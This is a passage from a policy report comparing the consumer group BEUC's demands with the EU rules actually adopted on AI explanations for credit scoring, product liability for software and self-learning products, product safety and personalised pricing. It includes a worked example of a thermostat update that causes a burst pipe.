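Under BEUC's 2020 demand, the borrower would not have had to show how much the bank relied on the score. In every case, she could have objected, asked for a human to intervene and received an explanation. Under BEUC's 2019 paper, the bank would also have had to tell her beforehand what data it would process and why.

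The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act classed credit scoring as high-risk because a score can determine access to housing, electricity and phone services as well as loans. It exempted small providers that built a system for their own use. A credit-scoring agency would have had to test its system and keep records, but borrowers would have gained no new rights against the agency or the lender.

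The adopted Act requires the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system. She can ask for an explanation under Article 86 even if an employee made the final decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her that right, so for a fully automated refusal she would rely on the GDPR. If the score comes from a simple regression, the agency may argue that the regression is not AI.

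She will also have to wait for the bank's duty to inform her to take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that changes the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III, including this one, to 2 December 2027. The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, the date in the 2024 text, but Article 86 depends on the postponed chapter to define which systems are high-risk.

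For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 comes closer to BEUC's demand. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis for the decision. The directive does not give the same rights to job applicants rejected with the help of an algorithm.

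### What an explanation should contain

In January 2026, BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* welcomed Article 86 but warned that it could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC asked for official guidelines on how companies should apply it, and for new legislation if the guidelines did not work.

BEUC wanted companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. A company that refused would have to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wanted guidance on how Article 86 fits with the GDPR, so that consumers would not receive conflicting explanations under different laws.

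BEUC's main concern was the link between explanations and complaints. A consumer who does not know what went wrong cannot complain effectively, so BEUC proposed that she first ask for an explanation under Article 86 and then, if it pointed to a violation, complain under Article 85. The explanation should therefore help her see whether the company had used biased data, skipped proper testing or failed to provide human oversight.

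BEUC relied on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the Court said that an explanation must enable people to use their other rights. BEUC also cited the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who similarly argued that someone with a right to correct errors needs to be able to see them.

The argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond the text of Article 86, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not how the provider trained or tested the system. A bank that bought its software may not know those details. If the bank does know of a violation, BEUC's reading would require it to give the customer evidence against itself, and companies are likely to resist that. BEUC also wrote that Article 86 uses the same wording as the GDPR, but the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's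 role.

According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany showed that people cannot use the most popular methods of explaining a model to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. Discrimination is especially hard to see in a single case because it usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

A consumer organisation could make that comparison if it had the data. In 2021 BEUC asked for consumer organisations to have access to providers' documentation and be able to request audits. The adopted Act gives this access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, but not to consumer organisations.

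## Liability, product safety and consumer law

Liability law provides compensation when a smart device causes harm, such as flooding a kitchen. BEUC wanted the EU to rewrite the main part of that law, the Product Liability Directive of 1985.

### How the 1985 rules worked

The directive made producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. A product was defective if it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

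Producers had several defences. A producer did not have to pay if the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Claims expired three years after the victim learned the relevant facts or ten years after the product went on sale, whichever came first.

The directive covered death, injury and damage to private property, but property damage only above €500. BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0* (2020), the detailed paper behind the liability demands in its June response, cited a 2018 Commission evaluation. According to the evaluation, either four out of five victims who did not claim had suffered damage below the threshold, or four out of five cases never led to a claim because the damage was below it. The wording allows both readings. Difficulty proving the defect or its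 link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims.

These rules suit physical products that were defective when they left the factory, such as a kettle with a bad wire, but are harder to apply to software. The Commission had confirmed in 1988 that software was a product, but at that time software came on disks. A program inside a device counted as part of the product, but it was unclear whether an app that the consumer downloads separately was a "movable", the directive's term for a product.

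If a company introduces a fault through an update two years after the sale, it could argue in its defence that the defect did not exist when the product was sold. Products that keep learning may also change in ways their makers did not plan. When a device depends on a manufacturer, an app developer and a data service, the victim may not know which of them to sue.

The European Commission described most of these problems in the report on safety and liability that it published with the White Paper. It added that victims might be unable to examine an algorithm without help from the company they were suing. It still thought existing laws could "in principle" cope.

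### What BEUC wanted to change

BEUC's main demand was to reverse the burden of proof. The injured person would only have to prove "damage resulting from a product", and the producer would then have to show that the product had no defects. BEUC argued that the producer has the information and the technical means to investigate, while the consumer has neither. An expert group advising the Commission on liability had made the same argument in 2019.

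BEUC's demand that manufacturers bear the burden of proof also covered non-digital products. For example, if someone cut himself on an ordinary kitchen knife and proved that the knife caused the injury, the manufacturer would have to prove that it was not defective.

BEUC also asked the Commission to revise four basic terms, and its May paper set out how:

- **Product** would include everything tangible or intangible, including digital services and content.
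- **Defect** would cover any failure to meet users' reasonable expectations, including on cybersecurity and data protection. A missing update would count if it led to harm.
- **Damage** would include the loss of data. The €500 threshold would go, and so would the option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million.
- **Producer** would include software developers and other professionals in the supply chain. They would be jointly liable, so the victim could claim the full amount from any of them.

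For self-learning products, BEUC went further and wanted any unintended behaviour that causes harm to count as a defect. Its example was a smart fridge that orders the wrong groceries. The producer would have to pay compensation even if nobody could have built a better fridge. There is a case for this, since the producer can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, but it would make the producer an insurer against its product's errors, and the requirement to show a defect would barely limit liability.

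BEUC also wanted to abolish the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. Industry had warned since 1985 that this would make insurance premiums soar, and BEUC replied that there was no evidence of this. But only a few countries had dropped the defence, so there was little experience to judge from.

Under BEUC's proposal, online marketplaces would be liable in five situations, such as when they had clear evidence that products on their sites broke the rules. BEUC cited tests in which two thirds of 250 products from marketplaces were unsafe and illegal. It also cited a July 2019 US ruling against Amazon, but the full appeals court had set it aside a month later.

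### A separate regime for risky AI?

In the White Paper, the European Commission wanted to assess all options without committing to any, including changes to the Product Liability Directive and to national liability laws. It also asked for views on adapting the burden of proof. In the accompanying report, the Commission raised the possibility of strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI that exposes the public to serious risks, such as driverless cars and delivery robots. For all other AI, it was considering easing the burden of proof.

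BEUC supported a risk-based approach to duties before sale but thought it made little sense for compensation, since a person whose arm is broken by a robot needs the same treatment whether the robot is high-risk or low-risk. BEUC also argued that a separate regime would confuse consumers, that a product's risk class could become outdated as the product changed, and that national rules for low-risk AI would diverge. In its June response, BEUC was more flexible. It said the Commission should carefully assess special rules, but that they must not replace a reform of the directive.

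Wahl (2020) reports in *Commission* that 60.7% of consultation respondents favoured revising the directive to cover risks from certain AI applications, and 47% favoured adapting national liability rules for all AI. These figures do not show how many wanted to reverse the burden of proof.

BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, doubted that the EU needed even presumptions in favour of consumers. It cited a study which found that the burden of proof had not made the directive less effective, because most cases were settled and evidence had not been an obstacle. But data on settlements leave out people who never made a claim. BEUC's figure of 53% may instead overstate the problem, because it does not show how many of the rejected claims were justified.

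A full reversal of the burden of proof would also make producers pay for some accidents that their products did not cause. If a house fire destroys all the evidence, the maker of a smart heater could hardly prove that the heater was sound.

### Two proposals and one withdrawal

*Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, the European Commission's 2021 proposal, contained no rules on compensation. The Commission left liability to separate initiatives, which would "build on and complement" the Act.

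On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives, one to replace the Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive. The second would have changed national rules on fault, under which a victim must show that someone acted wrongly. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

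The AI Liability Directive mattered because product liability leaves out many kinds of harm. A consumer who is refused a loan because of a biased credit score has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so she cannot claim compensation even under the new product liability rules. A claim based on fault might succeed, depending on national law.

BEUC saw progress in some areas but said the proposals did not go far enough, according to The Irish Times' *Consumer body seeks stronger liability rules for AI* (2022). BEUC argued that AI's complexity would make it practically impossible for consumers to get compensation. In *Product liability*, BEUC's German member, vzbv, called the product liability proposal a missed opportunity because consumers would have hardly any chance of proving a defect in a connected device.

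In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it, and that it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It formally withdrew the directive in October. The loan applicant can still rely on national fault rules, and has a right to compensation under the GDPR if the lender or credit agency broke data protection law.

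### What the new directive changed

Product liability reform, which BEUC had treated as essential, became law. The table compares BEUC's demands with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

| BEUC's demand | The new directive |
|---|---|
| Reverse the burden of proof | The claimant keeps the burden, but presumptions can help her |
| Cover software, digital services and content | Covers software, and digital services that a product needs in order to work; excludes non-commercial open-source software |
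| Widen "defect" beyond safety | Still about safety, but courts must consider cybersecurity and the ability to learn |
| Compensate for lost data; drop the threshold and cap | Yes, except for data used professionally |
| Make all professionals in the chain jointly liable | Joint liability, but only for listed types of company |
| Make marketplaces liable in five situations | Liable only if they seem to be the seller and cannot name a responsible EU company or their supplier within a month |
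| Abolish the defence for undiscoverable defects | Kept, although countries can make exceptions |
| Allow claims for 20 years | 10 years, or 25 for injuries that take long to appear |
| Create a register of cases | A public database of court judgments |

Legislators largely met BEUC's demands on software and data, but they had heard the same points from the Commission's own experts, so it is hard to isolate BEUC's influence. They did not adopt its broader idea of a defect, so neither a privacy breach nor unintended behaviour by a self-learning product is a defect in itself.

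On the burden of proof, Article 10 starts from the 1985 rule: the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But a court must presume that the product is defective if

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over;
- the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

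If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties even after disclosure, for example because the product is technically complex, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

The difference between the directive and a full reversal of the burden of proof matters most when nobody can explain the accident. The company would lose such a case under BEUC's scheme, but under the directive the consumer loses unless she can establish the conditions for one of the presumptions.

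The rule for difficult cases will probably help more in some countries than in others. German civil courts normally demand near certainty, so claimants there benefit from having to show only that a defect is likely. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule may change little there.

Access to evidence could help claimants everywhere. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential.

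### Slow progress in the member states

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The first did so only around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In June about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). So some countries will probably miss the deadline. Consumers there could not rely on the directive itself against a company, although courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

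The new rules cover only products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Courts will therefore apply the 1985 rules to older products well into the 2030s.

### An example: a faulty thermostat update

Suppose a family buys a smart thermostat. Two winters later, while they are away, the manufacturer sends an update that a software firm wrote for it. The update switches off the heating during a frost, and a pipe bursts. The water ruins €4,000 worth of flooring and furniture, as well as a hard drive with the family's photos.

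Under the 1985 rules, the family would have to prove that the update was faulty and that it caused the pipe to burst. The manufacturer could blame the boiler or the internet connection. Even if the family proved the fault, the manufacturer could argue that the thermostat had worked properly when it went on sale. It would be unclear whether the software firm was a producer, or whether the photos counted as property. In some countries the court would deduct €500 from the award.

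Under BEUC's scheme, the family would have to show that the thermostat was involved in the damage. The manufacturer and the software firm would be jointly liable unless they could prove there was no defect. The date of the update would not matter, and the family could claim for the photos and the first €500.

Under the new directive, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. The family can ask the court to order disclosure of the thermostat's logs. If the logs show that the thermostat switched off the heating for no reason, that is probably an obvious malfunction, and a burst pipe is a typical result. The family would then be in almost the same position as under BEUC's scheme. If the logs are missing or unclear, the family would be worse off, although a refusal to disclose evidence would count against the manufacturer.

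The directive also covers the destroyed photos, but the family may get little for them. The family can recover financial losses, such as the cost of restoring the files. Compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.

If the family bought the thermostat in 2024, the 1985 rules would normally apply even if the faulty update came in 2027. Their lawyer might argue that the update was itself a new product, since software now counts as one.

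### Product safety

Product safety law is meant to prevent harm before it happens. The General Product Safety Directive of 2001 required producers to sell only safe products, but BEUC pointed out that the directive's definition of a product did not explicitly include software. It was also unclear who was responsible for the safety of products that learn. BEUC wanted "security by design and by default", which would oblige manufacturers to build in basic protection, such as encryption and strong authentication, from the start.

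BEUC's members had gathered evidence that many manufacturers did not make their smart products secure. The Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond found 27 vulnerabilities in ten products, including baby cameras and children's watches. In Belgium, Test Achats installed 19 smart devices in a house and invited two ethical hackers to attack them. BEUC reported that the hackers found weaknesses in more than half of the devices within five days. These tests show that insecure products were easy to find, but not how common they were across the market.

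The European Commission agreed with much of this. In the White Paper, it gave the example of a children's smartwatch that may not hurt the child who wears it but could let a stranger reach the child. Authorities might find it hard to intervene in such a case.

The 2023 General Product Safety Regulation replaced the directive and has applied since 13 December 2024. Companies assessing a product's safety must now consider its cybersecurity and ability to learn, where relevant. Anyone who substantially changes a product, even digitally, can become subject to the manufacturer's duties. The regulation's definition of a product still does not mention software. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closer to security by design, because it requires makers of connected products to fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Under the 2024 text, most of its duties start in December 2027.

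### Commercial surveillance and personalised prices

Even a secure device can be used against its owner's interests. BEUC warned that companies were using smart assistants and online services to watch consumers closely, find their weaknesses and influence what they buy. It asked the Commission to restrict systems that depend on this surveillance, and complained that the White Paper's idea of high risk seemed to leave out everyday activities such as shopping.

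BEUC also complained about pricing, citing research suggesting that a brand can profit from charging higher prices to less tech-savvy customers. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not establish how often companies do it. BEUC called for no automated price differentiation, which would cover much insurance pricing. The call included "non-personalised" assessments, so it would also stop an airline from automatically raising everyone's fares as a plane fills up.

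BEUC did not mention that the EU had adopted a rule on personalised prices in November 2019. Since May 2022, the rule has required online sellers to tell consumers when a price is personalised using automated decision-making. But sellers do not have to reveal what other people pay, so a consumer still cannot tell whether her price is a discount or a surcharge.

Much of consumer law assumes that people can protect themselves if they receive the essential information. BEUC questioned whether this assumption still holds when nobody can trace how an algorithm reached its decision, and it wanted the Commission to review the main consumer directives.

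The European Commission answered in 2021 that existing law could cover manipulation the AI Act did not ban, but some of the law it relied on had not yet been adopted. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, prohibits online platforms from manipulating users through the design of their interfaces and from targeting advertisements using children's profiles or sensitive data, such as health information.

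The Commission then reviewed consumer law and reported in October 2024 that the law only partly protected people online. It estimated the harm to consumers at €7.9 billion a year or more. These findings undermine the Commission's 2021 answer, at least for practices that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

The Commission now plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, so any new limits on personalised prices are probably years away.
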